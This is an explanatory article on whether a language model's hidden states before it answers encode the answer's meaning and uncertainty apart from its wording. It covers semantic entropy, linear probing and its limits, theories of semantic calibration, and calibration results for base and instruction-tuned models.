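# Whether a Language Model's Hidden States Hold the Meaning of an Answer Apart from Its Wording Before It Starts to Write

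## What the question asks and the terms it needs

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to predict how a piece of text continues. It answers a question one small piece of text at a time, and it can word the same answer in many ways, such as "Paris", "It's Paris" or "The capital of France is Paris". Some researchers have argued that before the model writes the first word, its internal state already holds the meaning of the answer and the model's uncertainty about it, separately from the wording. If they are right, a single pass over the question could give an estimate of uncertainty that otherwise requires sampling ten answers.

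The view runs several claims together, and separating them takes some vocabulary, beginning with what an internal state is.

### What exists before the first word

A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, often three or four characters long. Most current models are transformers, networks that consist of a stack of layers. For each token the network starts with a vector, a long list of numbers, and each layer in turn adds something to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, write the step at layer $\ell$ as

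$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

The attention term brings in information from other positions in the text. In a model that writes from left to right, it uses only the current position and earlier ones. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) term works on each position separately, and its input $h'_\ell$ is the vector with attention's contribution added. A hidden state is the vector at one token position after one layer, so a model with 36 layers computes 720 hidden states for a 20-token prompt.

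To get the next token, the model takes the last layer's hidden state at the last position and turns it into probabilities over its whole vocabulary. In the notation of *Lapras* (2026), a paper on models that reason without writing,

$$p_t = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U h_t / \tau)$$

The matrix $W_U$ has one row for each token in the vocabulary, so it produces one score per token. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one. A higher temperature $\tau$ spreads the probability more evenly across tokens. A sampling rule then picks a token, and the model appends it to the text and repeats the computation with one more position, until it produces a token that marks the end.

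After the model reads the prompt and before it writes anything, it has hidden states for every prompt token at every layer and none for the answer. The hidden states at the last prompt token, 36 of them in the example, make up the pre-answer state. This is the natural place to look for a ready-made answer because the model computes the first answer token directly from it. But when the model writes its fifth word, attention can still reach the hidden states at the word "France", so an answer can use information that never passed through the last prompt token. The architecture only requires the pre-answer state to contain enough information to produce the first token, and training may or may not push more into it.

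Chance enters only at the end of this process. Shkolnikov (2026) explains in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that the token history determines the model's state, the state determines the scores for possible next tokens, and only then does a rule select one, either at random or by taking the top score. If someone asks a model the same question ten times and gets ten different answers, the model was in the same state before it began each one.

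### Semantic entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_i$, it equals $-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, in nats. It is zero when one outcome has all the probability and grows as the probability spreads over more outcomes. The entropy of the next-token distribution measures uncertainty about the next token, which can differ a good deal from uncertainty about the answer. For example, a model that always names Paris as the capital of France may still split its probability between "Paris", "It" and "The" for the first token. If a model always opens with "The capital is", the entropy of its first token is zero, even when the city that follows is uncertain.

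Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced semantic entropy to measure the spread over answers instead. They sample a number of answers to one question and sort them into groups with the same meaning. Two answers belong together if each entails the other, that is, if one could infer either from the other with the question as context. The context matters: "Paris" alone asserts nothing, but as a reply to "What is the capital of France?" it entails the full sentence. The probability of a string $s$ after a prompt $x$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The probability of a meaning $c$ is the sum over all the strings that express it, and semantic entropy is the entropy of those sums:

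$$p(c \mid x) = \sum_{s \in c} p(s \mid x), \qquad SE(x) = -\sum_{c} p(c \mid x)\,\ln p(c \mid x)$$

In their illustration, a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5, "It's Paris" 0.4 and "London" 0.1. The entropy over these strings is 0.94. Merging the first two, which mean the same thing, leaves probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and lowers the entropy to 0.33.

*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) added a "discrete" version of semantic entropy that doesn't need token probabilities. In this version, the probability of a meaning is the share of sampled answers that fall in its group. Suppose a model is asked the question about France ten times, and is then asked ten times where some obscure painter was born.

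| Ten sampled answers | Entropy over strings | Groups by meaning | Semantic entropy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Paris" 3, "It's Paris" 3, "The capital of France is Paris" 4 | 1.09 nats | one group of 10 | 0 |
| "Naples" 4, "Rome" 3, "Berlin" 3 | 1.09 nats | groups of 4, 3 and 3 | 1.09 nats |

The shares in both rows are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4, so the entropy over strings is 0.361 + 0.361 + 0.367 = 1.09 in each. The three Paris answers entail one another, so they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy over groups is zero because the logarithm of 1 is zero. No two of the three birthplaces entail each other, so each forms its own group and the entropy stays at 1.09.

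All of this depends on who or what judges entailment. Kuhn and colleagues used a small language model that specialises in the task. Checked against hand labels for 300 answers, it was right 92.7% of the time on trivia questions and 95.5% on questions about a given passage. Farquhar and colleagues preferred GPT-3.5 as the judge, and they report a case where the grouping failed. When asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a Llama 2 model sometimes answered "1998" and sometimes "1 October 1998". The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the method put the answers in two groups and flagged the model as uncertain. Whether these are one answer or two depends on what the questioner wanted to know. An answer meaning is therefore a class of strings that a stated judge treats as giving the same answer, and any finding that a model stores "the meaning" depends on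 that judge's decisions.

Farquhar and colleagues tested whether wrong answers tend to have high semantic entropy, and measured this by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the chance that the score ranks a random positive case (here a wrong answer) above a random negative one (a right answer). Suppose two wrong answers have semantic entropies of 1.09 and 0.33, and two right ones have 0 and 0.50. The wrong answer has the higher entropy in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so doubling them all would not change it. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy over strings.

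A low value does not certify an answer as true. A model that has absorbed a common misconception will repeat it in all ten samples and score zero. Farquhar and colleagues aim only at answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, such as a drug target that changes with the random seed. (How closely the share of the largest group matches the rate at which it is right is a further question, that of semantic calibration.)

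### A spread of answers or a settled one

The ten birthplace answers all started from the same pre-answer state, so that state cannot have contained a choice of Naples for four of them and Rome for three. At most it held probabilities for the possible answers, and even a perfect reading of it would predict the sampled answer only four times in ten. The state before the Paris answers, by contrast, determines the answer's meaning but not its wording.

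Shkolnikov tested this on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The models saw ten numbered options, with an instruction to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". Every run in which a model did so had the same transcript and hence the same state. When Shkolnikov later asked for the choice, the answers were spread over the ten options. In a second version, the prompt named option 8 as the secret choice, and the models then put about 99.9% of their answer probability on it. Once a sampled choice had entered the text, later answers matched it in about 99% of branches. The models could therefore keep a settled choice, but the instruction to choose had not created one.

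*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) similarly uses the example of a dialogue agent playing twenty questions. The agent produces replies that fit its earlier ones rather than committing to one object at the start, so in effect a whole set of objects remains possible. The paper extends the comparison to the roles an agent can play, with the caveat that none of this implies that the agent explicitly represents those roles.

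"Holding a distribution" over answers can mean two things. In the weak sense, every prompt fixes the odds of every answer, and anyone could estimate those odds by running the model a thousand times and counting. A loaded die also fixes its odds this way, without containing a list of them. The dispute is over the stronger sense, which requires that a simple function can recover the odds from the numbers in the model's hidden state before it starts to answer.

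Being settled also needs a threshold, and researchers put it in different places. *Lapras* puts the point of commitment at the first answer token to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.95. By that standard a model that wavers between "Paris", "It" and "The" has not committed, though its answer is never in doubt. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, work at the level of answers. For a yes-or-no question they add up the probabilities of a fixed list of wordings for each answer and take the difference of the logarithms:

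$$\delta = \ln P(\text{yes wordings}) - \ln P(\text{no wordings})$$

The model counts as committed once the absolute value of $\delta$ reaches 2, which puts about 88% probability on the favoured answer, provided that this is the eventual answer and the favourite does not change again. In tests on Qwen3-4B, using small arithmetic questions and a response format that put the verdict on the last line, commitment came an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict.

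Commitment comes before the visible answer, but not necessarily before the first word. In the basic version of the task, the model committed at about token 26, after it had been writing for some time, and gave its verdict at about token 43. Commitment also did not depend on the answer being right, since in one variant the model committed ahead of time to eight wrong answers.

### What a linear probe can and cannot show

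The usual tool for reading a hidden state is a linear probe, a classifier or regression of the simplest kind:

$$\hat{y} = g(Wh + b)$$

Here $h$ is the hidden state and $\hat{y}$ is the predicted property. The function $g$ turns scores into probabilities for a classifier and leaves them unchanged for a regression. The researcher fits $W$ and $b$ on examples where the property is known, without changing the language model. To predict uncertainty, for example, the researcher can fit a semantic entropy probe by collecting pre-answer states for many questions, computing each question's semantic entropy from sampled answers, and training the probe to predict the entropy from the state.

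The prompt determines the model's probability for each answer, so anyone who runs the model can work out the semantic entropy from the question's text alone. Predicting it from a hidden state is therefore less informative than it sounds. A linear probe's result is interesting because the probe is too weak to redo the model's work. If a stronger probe succeeds, we can't tell whether the property was in the state or the probe worked it out.

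In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) tested how much a probe can learn by itself. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they randomly gave every word in the vocabulary one of the 45 part-of-speech tags and trained the same kinds of probe on those labels, which a probe can predict well only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on the control, while a small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between real and control accuracy selectivity. It was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the network, so much of the network's accuracy on real parts of speech may come from its own learning rather than from what the hidden states encode.

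Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) criticise this method in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* because a control task gives "love" the same tag every time, although in English it can be a noun or a verb. The control task therefore hardly resembles language, and the best model for it is one that only memorises each word's tag.

A different limit of control tasks bears more directly on uncertainty. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) points out that they suit properties of single words, and that it is less clear how to build one for a property of a whole sentence. Semantic entropy belongs to a whole question, and in a typical test set each question occurs once. If the entropies were randomly shuffled, a probe could learn nothing that applied to new questions. Any probe, strong or weak, would fail on them, so the failure would be little evidence about the original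 result.

For such properties, the greater danger is that a probe relies on a real correlation with the wrong thing. A hidden state has thousands of dimensions, and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) gives this as a reason why probes can pick up spurious correlations. If questions about minor painters tend to have high entropy, a probe meant to detect entropy may learn to recognise minor painters instead. A transfer test, which fits the probe under one condition and applies it unchanged under another, helps detect this. Farquhar and colleagues ran such a test on a related probe, which predicts from the final hidden state whether the model will answer correctly. It performed worse on datasets other than the one it was trained on.

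A probe can read exactly the right property without showing that the model uses it. The probe and the model are trained separately, as Belinkov stresses, and later layers may not use what the probe finds. The experiments Belinkov reviews had mixed results. In one, researchers adjusted hidden states along the direction found by a probe for subject–verb agreement, and the model got better at agreement. In another, they removed properties that probes could read very well, and the model's word prediction did not necessarily get much worse. In a third, a probe recovered a property that the models did not need for their training task.

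### Four claims, and what would count for each

With these terms the original view divides into four claims.

| Claim | A result that would count for it |
| --- | --- |
| Uncertainty is readable from the pre-answer state | A linear probe predicts semantic entropy on new questions, and does so better than a predictor that sees only the question's text |
| The answer is readable from it | A probe picks out the coming answer meaning from several plausible ones, including where the first token does not give it away |
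| Meaning is stored apart from wording | A probe fitted on short answers works unchanged on sentence answers, and the part of the state it reads stays put when only the wording changes |
| The model uses what the probe reads | Altering that part of the state changes the answer in the predicted direction, and equally large alterations elsewhere do not |

None of the first three guarantees the next. A state could encode that a name is unfamiliar, and so predict a wide spread of answers, without encoding what those answers will be. A probe could also read the answer from the state only because the answer is the next token. When a model replies with the single word "Paris", its pre-answer state must favour the token "Paris", so a probe that detects this has found the wording as much as the meaning. A full-sentence reply is a better test because the city's name comes several tokens later.

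Showing that meaning is stored apart from wording takes the most evidence. A reading of the meaning must stay the same when the phrasing changes, and a reading of the phrasing must stay the same when the meaning changes. A probe that needs refitting for each prompt format would show that the information is present each time, but not that the model keeps it in one place regardless of format.

The claim about use calls for an intervention, that is, a change to the hidden states in the middle of a run. A common one erases whatever a probe reads. If $w$ is the probe's direction, the edited state is

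$$\tilde{h} = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}\, w$$

which leaves nothing along $w$ for the probe to detect. Another, activation patching, copies the relevant part of the state from a run on one prompt into a run on a second prompt and checks whether the output shifts towards the first. Some philosophers would let nothing count as a representation without evidence of this kind: Harding's criteria, which *Representation in large language models* (2025) compares with its own, include the condition that the system uses the information to perform its task. An intervention with no effect is harder to interpret. As Barez and colleagues note, a model may carry the same information in several places, and then it can answer just as before when one copy is gone.

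## The argument that a model must know its answer before it writes

The case for an early answer starts from how a model produces text. Put informally, it has four steps:

1. The prompt fixes the model's probability for every string it could write, and therefore for every answer meaning.
2. The model can express one answer meaning in many wordings, and the probability of the meaning is the sum of theirs.
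3. To divide its probability correctly among the wordings, the model needs the probability of the meaning before it picks one.
4. So its pre-answer state carries the possible meanings and their probabilities before the model settles on a wording.

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) give the most developed version of this argument in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. Informally, they argue that a semantically calibrated model must "know", before it has worked out the wording, how likely it is to give an answer that means Paris. By "know" they mean that a simple calculation added to those the model already does would give this probability.

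Steps 1 and 2 hold for any language model, but step 3 doesn't follow from them, because a model needs only the probabilities for the first token before it starts to write.

### Information that is there but hard to read

One can reach step 4 without step 3, but this makes the conclusion trivial. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that in a standard transformer, two different prompts almost never lead to the same final-layer state at the last token. More exactly, the probability of a collision is zero if the initial weights come from a continuous random distribution and training runs for a finite number of gradient steps.

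The proof treats the squared distance between the two prompts' states as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it around each point. Such a function is zero either everywhere or only on a set of weights with no volume. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out the first case by constructing weights that give the two prompts different states. They also ran billions of comparisons on six language models and found no collisions.

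The state thus identifies the prompt, and the prompt determines the answer probabilities, so the state determines them too. But the theorem also holds for an untrained network with random weights. Such a network's state after "What is the capital of France?" identifies the question, so someone who knows geography could supply the answer, even though the network has learned none. Extracting information from the state may also be hard. The method that Nikolaou and colleagues use to recover prompts needs the hidden states at every position, and they leave open how to recover prompts efficiently from the last one alone. The theorem therefore doesn't show whether a linear probe could read the answer probabilities from the state.

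### When the answer comes late in the sentence

Suppose a model answers every question about capitals in the form "The capital of France is Paris". The first token is always "The", and the next few repeat words from the question. The city doesn't affect any prediction until the model has written "is". The model can then attend to "France" in the prompt and use every layer to look up the capital, so next-token prediction doesn't require it to have found Paris any earlier. But if the model replies with the single word "Paris", it has to finish the same lookup at the last prompt token.

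Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, discuss a nearly identical sentence, "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may have a representation of Austin at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin" later. But predicting "is" doesn't require the capital's name, so the early representation probably doesn't help produce "is". They use the term "planning" only when a representation of a later word both causes that word and shapes the text leading up to it.

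A small example from Hu, Ahn and colleagues (2024), in *The Belief State Transformer*, proves that perfect next-token prediction is possible without early knowledge. It uses a language with only two texts, ACA and BCB, each with probability one half. The last letter repeats the first, and the C between them plays the part of "The capital of France is". Hu and colleagues define a predictor that works as follows:

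| Text so far | Vector | Prediction for the next letter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nothing | (−1, −1) | A or B, half each |
| A | (−1, 1) | C |
| B | (−1, 1) | C |
| AC | (1, −1) | A |
| BC | (1, 1) | B |

The predictor's loss is one bit on the first letter, which is random, and zero on the other two, so no predictor can do better. Yet its vector after A is the same as its vector after B, so no function of that vector can recover the last letter. The predictor still gets that letter right because it computes a new vector from the whole text so far, as a transformer can do through attention.

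A real transformer would not match this exactly, since the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues implies that its vectors for A and B would differ at least slightly. But the difference could be tiny or hard to extract, and making it easier to read would not lower the loss.

Training a model to predict several later tokens at once doesn't guarantee that it will represent its answer before writing, either. Hu and colleagues show this with a language of four texts, DAA, DBB, SAB and SBA. The last two letters match after D and differ after S, but in both cases each letter taken separately is equally likely to be A or B. After reading the first letter, a model can therefore predict each of the other two separately as well as possible without distinguishing D from S.

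Knowing the answer early is more useful when the opening depends on what follows. The text "Someone who handles financial records is" continues with "an accountant", and the model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes the noun. Hanna and Ameisen tested five Qwen-3 models, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on such texts. All five got "a" right more than 80% of the time, but only the largest did so for "an", and the two smallest always chose "a". In a parallel test with "is" and "are", models that could work out that one dog was left still wrote "there are 1 dog". So a smaller model may do without early knowledge even where it would lower the loss, and make some grammatical mistakes.

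How much information about its answer a model needs before it writes depends on how much the answer affects the opening words. Many answers require some information but not all of it. If a model asked for the capital of France sometimes replies "Paris" and sometimes "The capital of France is Paris", it needs some information about the city from the start, because it has to give "Paris" a higher probability than "Lyon" as the first token. If it opens with "I think" only when its answers vary between samples, the first token depends on its uncertainty but not on which answer it will give.

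### Why hidden states carry more than the next word needs

Trained networks often carry information about later tokens even when the next token doesn't depend on that information. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) trained small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models, which are random processes that move among hidden states and emit a symbol at each step. An ideal observer keeps a probability for each hidden state and updates it after every symbol. This set of probabilities, called the observer's belief state, determines the probability of every possible sequence of later symbols.

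One of their processes produces two random bits and then a third, which is 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match. It has 36 belief states, many of which give the same odds for the next bit but different odds for later ones. A linear regression on the network's hidden states recovered these belief states. Distances between the recovered states closely followed the true distances (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) but followed differences in next-token probabilities much less well (0.31).

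*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) claims that a transformer that minimises next-token loss must represent the probabilities of the whole future. The example of ACA and BCB shows that the final vector at a single position need not do so. The result of Shai and colleagues is also weaker than this claim. In the three-bit process, they found the belief states only when they combined the hidden states from all layers, not in the final layer alone. A network can drop distinctions before its output if they don't affect the next token, so a probe of only the last layer may miss information that the pre-answer state holds in earlier layers.

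*Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) compares two explanations for how information about later tokens gets into a model's hidden states. Under the pre-caching explanation, the model computes something at one position because later positions will need it, even though it is useless for predicting the next token. Under the breadcrumbs explanation, what the model computes to predict the next token happens to help with later ones too.

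Pre-caching can arise because training adds up the losses at all positions, and later positions read earlier hidden states through attention. If $\theta_i$ stands for the weights as the model uses them at position $i$, and $\ell_j$ for the loss at position $j$, the gradient that training follows is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_i \sum_{j \ge i} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

The terms with $j > i$ adjust the computation at one position to improve the prediction at a later one. Wu and colleagues removed these terms and called the resulting models myopic because they learn to compute only what helps with the immediate prediction.

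The first experiment used a task that a small network can hardly do without computing ahead. At random moments, the network has to output the sum of $\sin(10x)$ over the last ten inputs $x$. Two layers are enough if the network computes each sine when its input arrives and adds the sines up later. Ordinary training produced such a network, with an error below 0.1. Myopic networks had errors between 0.97 and 1.26, while a network that always outputs zero would have an error of 1.26.

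The difference was small on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with ordinary training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that could not use earlier words had a loss of 5.33. Most of the benefit of earlier hidden states therefore came from breadcrumbs. But a further test on models of up to 2.8 billion parameters found that pre-caching mattered more in larger models. Even the largest of these is small by current standards, so the GPT-2 result may be weak evidence about today's models.

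Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add a third explanation, which they call circuit sharing. A transformer uses the same weights at every position, so a calculation it learns because it is useful at one position can also run at positions where it isn't.

This may be the most natural explanation when the city name comes late in the answer. A model that has learned to look up Paris for a one-word reply may run the same lookup at the end of the question when it is about to write a full sentence. A probe could then find the city in the hidden state before the answer begins, even though the first token doesn't need it and training never encouraged the model to prepare it for later use.

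Rofin and colleagues also tested whether pre-cached features make later tokens predictable. They switched off individual features in Gemma 2 2B and compared the effect on the next token with the effect on later ones. They also trained a linear map to predict tokens up to five places beyond the next one from a hidden state. The map relied less on features that mainly affect later tokens, which favours the breadcrumbs explanation. However, they studied the finished model, so the result doesn't show how each feature arose in training. In a separate experiment on tiny models trained on children's stories, myopic and ordinary training differed widely (3.29 against 2.53), so the balance between the explanations varies with the model and the text.

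How much information a model holds about its later output before it starts to write also varies with the task. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) reports that on text from a formal grammar, the computation before the first output token held information mainly about the next few tokens. In models trained to find paths, it also held a good deal of information about later steps.

### How calibration connects to early knowledge

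Nakkiran and colleagues start from the model's outputs. They want to explain when a model's answers will be semantically calibrated, and their explanation includes early knowledge of the answer as a condition.

The argument starts with a collapsing function $B$, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer string $z$ and returns one of $K$ classes. For studying meaning, $B$ is a strong language model that puts "Paris" and "It's Paris" in the same class, but the theory allows any function. As in semantic entropy, the probability of a class, $\pi_x(k)$, is the sum of the probabilities of its strings.

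Let $k^*$ be the most probable class. Its probability $v = \pi_x(k^*)$ is the model's semantic confidence on that question. If $y$ is the correct answer, the model is perfectly confidence-calibrated when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}\{B_x(y)=k^*\} - v \,\big|\, v\,\big] = 0$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ is 1 when the top class is correct and 0 otherwise. So among the questions where the model's confidence is 70%, its top answer is correct 70% of the time.

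Suppose instead that the top answer is right on only 60% of those questions. One could improve the model by lowering the probability of every string in the top class whenever the confidence is 70%. Nakkiran and colleagues consider all corrections of this kind:

$$\tilde p(z \mid x) \propto p(z \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(\tau(v)\,\mathbf{1}\{B_x(z)=k^*\}\big)$$

The function $\tau$ assigns each level of confidence a number between −1 and 1. In the example, multiplying the top class's probability of 0.7 by $e^{\tau(0.7)} = 0.643$ gives 0.45, against 0.3 for everything else. Rescaling then gives the top class a probability of 60%. This reduces the average loss on those questions by 0.023 nats. Within the top class, the wordings keep their relative probabilities.

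A model is locally loss-optimal if no correction of this kind lowers its average loss. By Theorem 7, a model is perfectly confidence-calibrated exactly when it is locally loss-optimal in this sense. The proof asks what happens when one applies only a small fraction of a correction. The loss then changes at the rate

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\tau(v)\,(v - \mathbf{1}\{B_x(y)=k^*\})\big]$$

which is zero for every choice of $\tau$ exactly when confidence equals accuracy at every level. Since the loss is convex in the size of the correction, a larger correction can't help where a small one doesn't. Nakkiran and colleagues also prove an approximate version, in which a small calibration error goes with a small possible gain in loss.

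### What a correction requires token by token

A language model outputs next-token probabilities, so it can't directly rescale whole answers. To work out what a correction needs at each token, Nakkiran and colleagues define the intermediate confidence

$$g_i(z_{\le i};x) = \Pr\big[B_x(z)=k^* \,\big|\, x, z_{\le i}\big]$$

This is the chance that the finished answer will fall in class $k^*$, given its first $i$ tokens. Before the model writes anything, it equals the semantic confidence, $g_0 = v$. Theorem 10 then gives the corrected next-token probabilities:

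$$\tilde p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i}) \propto p(z_i \mid x, z_{<i})\,\big[1 + (e^{\tau(g_0)} - 1)\, g_i(z_{\le i};x)\big]$$

The bracket averages the correction factor over all possible continuations of the answer, where the factor is $e^{\tau}$ for those that end in the top class and 1 for the rest. Given $g_0$ and $g_i$, applying the correction takes only a small, fixed calculation. The theorem does not establish how hard it is for the model to compute $g_0$ and $g_i$.

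We can use this formula to work out when a correction affects the first token. Suppose a model gives Naples a 70% chance and Rome a 30% chance of being a painter's birthplace, and the correction should lower Naples to 60%. The factor is again 0.643.

| How the model words its answers | Chance of Naples after each possible first token | Corrected first token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One word | 1 after "Naples", 0 after "Rome" | "Naples" falls from 70% to 60% |
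| "She …" (75%) or "Probably …" (25%) | 0.8 after "She", 0.4 after "Probably" | "She" falls from 75% to 71% |
| Always "She was born in …" | 0.7 after "She" | No change |

When every answer begins "She was born in", the bracket equals 0.75 after "She". But "She" is the only candidate, so this factor cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. The same happens at "was", "born" and "in". The whole correction is therefore made at the city, where the semantic confidence is the model's probability for "Naples" as the next token. A model that always uses this template can make the correction without estimating its confidence before it starts to write.

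The factor cancels whenever every candidate token gives the answer the same chance of ending in the top class. The model needs early information about its answer to the extent that its choice of opening words is tied to that answer, as with "She" and "Probably".

### Which steps have a proof

The full theory is a chain of three implications, and Nakkiran and colleagues say openly that they have not proved all of it.

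| Step | Support |
| --- | --- |
| If the model knows its intermediate confidences, it can easily learn the corrections | Theorem 10 proves that a small circuit can represent them; that training would find them is a conjecture |
| If the model can easily learn a correction that lowers the loss, pretraining has already made it | An assumption, with a proof of a weaker result |
| If no such correction lowers the loss, the model is calibrated | Theorem 7, which also proves the converse |

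The argument assumes that pretraining leaves no easy improvements unused. The closest proof comes from Błasiok and colleagues, who showed that minimising the loss over a family of somewhat larger networks gives local loss optimality for corrections that smaller networks can represent. The assumption is fairly weak, since the model need not be the best possible one, but the test questions must resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues would therefore not be surprised by poor calibration on questions about common misconceptions. The assumption also applies only to training with cross-entropy loss, so it doesn't cover models trained by reinforcement learning.

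Nakkiran and colleagues replace the intermediate confidences with a condition on the question alone, which they can test. Their Claim 11 is that a model will be confidence-calibrated on a set of questions if it can easily learn to map each question to the distribution over the model's own answer classes. The model doesn't have to know which answer is correct. They present the claim as a heuristic. It covers only the first position, because they reason that the prediction is probably hardest before any of the answer exists. It also requires the model to learn the whole distribution, although Theorem 10 uses only the share of the top class.

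Claim 11 is that early knowledge leads to calibration, but it doesn't follow that a calibrated model has early knowledge. The model that always begins "She was born in" is a counterexample. If it gives Naples 60% when it reaches the city, and is right on 60% of such questions, it is perfectly calibrated whatever its pre-answer state contained. Nakkiran and colleagues found that base models are calibrated when they answer in full sentences as well as in single words. This fits their theory, but it can't establish that those models have the answer probabilities at the start. Poor calibration wouldn't prove that a model lacks early knowledge either, because a model could know how likely it is to give each answer and still be wrong more often than those probabilities suggest.

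Nakkiran and colleagues also test the condition in Claim 11 directly, by training a low-rank adapter. This is a small addition to a model that leaves the original weights alone and adds to each weight matrix the product of two much thinner matrices, here of rank 8. For each question they sample 50 answers from the original model and reduce each to its class. They then train the adapted model to give the class immediately after the question. If $q$ is the adapted model's distribution over classes, the remaining error is

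$$\mathrm{KL} = \mathbb{E}\big[-\ln q(B_x(z) \mid x)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[SE(x)\big]$$

or the adapted model's loss minus the average semantic entropy of the original. It is zero when the adapted model reproduces the original's answer distribution perfectly.

A low error shows only that a small change to the model lets it give its answer distribution immediately, not that the pre-answer state already contained that distribution. The adapter alters every layer, so it can make the network compute at the last prompt token what the original model would have computed several tokens later. If the original model always writes "The capital of France is Paris", the adapter might only need to make it reply "Paris", which would move the lookup to the end of the question. A linear probe can't move the computation in this way because it leaves the model unchanged.

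## What short and full-sentence answers show about the model's outputs

Researchers can measure a model's semantic calibration from its sampled answers alone. Nakkiran and colleagues did this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They tested both base models and instruct models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and chat.

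The questions came from four datasets: GSM8K (grade-school word problems), OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition mathematics), TriviaQA (trivia), and SimpleQA (factual questions that its makers selected to be hard for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o). Each prompt began with five solved examples whose format set the style of the answer. For a problem about how many clips Natalia sold, the example answer was "72" in the short style and "Natalia sold 72 clips in April and May combined" in the sentence style. In a third style, used only for mathematics, the examples showed step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The example sentences differed in structure to encourage the models to vary their wording.

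Nakkiran and colleagues used up to 10,000 questions per dataset and sampled 50 answers to each. A second model, Qwen3-14B, reduced each sentence to its core answer. On the trivia and factual questions, it also decided which core answers matched, so that "Seattle, WA" and "Seattle" counted as one. The tested model's confidence on a question is the share of its 50 answers that fall in the largest group of matching answers. The calibration error is roughly the average gap between confidence and accuracy across confidence levels. If a model has 70% confidence on every question and is right on 60% of them, its error is 0.10.

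### Base models in both styles

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated in both the short and the sentence style. The errors of three Qwen3 models on OpenMathInstruct-2 illustrate the pattern:

| Qwen3 model | Base, short | Base, sentence | Base, step by step | Instruct, sentence | Instruct, step by step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4B | 0.018 | 0.017 | 0.230 | 0.490 | 0.099 |
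| 8B | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14B | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

The table leaves out the instruct models' short answers, which have errors of about 0.95. To reach that figure, a model would have to be almost certain of nearly every answer and wrong nearly every time, so a formatting problem may be the cause.

Size made little difference to the base models' calibration. Even those with fewer than a billion parameters were well calibrated, and calibration error did not correlate with accuracy. A small model can answer few questions correctly and still be calibrated, as long as its answers vary widely on the questions it tends to get wrong.

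The full-sentence results are more surprising than the short-answer results. When an answer is a single token, the model's confidence is the probability it gives that token, and next-token training adjusts that probability directly. When the answer is a sentence, its probability is spread over many strings, and training doesn't sum their probabilities. But a model can be calibrated in sentences without knowing the answer before it starts to write, as the model that always begins "She was born in" illustrates.

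### What tuning changes

Many of the instruct models were poorly calibrated, usually because they were overconfident. To find out which kind of tuning was responsible, Nakkiran and colleagues compared the base model Mistral-7B with a version fine-tuned on example conversations, and with that same version after further training by direct preference optimization (DPO). DPO trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely relative to the other. The first two models, which learned by predicting text, were better calibrated than the DPO model, which was clearly miscalibrated.

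An example shows why training for reward can have this effect. Suppose Naples is right with probability 0.6 and Rome with probability 0.4, and a right answer earns one point. A model that gives each answer with those probabilities earns 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52 points on average, while one that always says Naples earns 0.6. Training for reward therefore pushes the model's confidence in Naples towards 100%, even though Naples is right only 60% of the time. The model's hidden states might still encode the 60% probability, but its answers would no longer show it.

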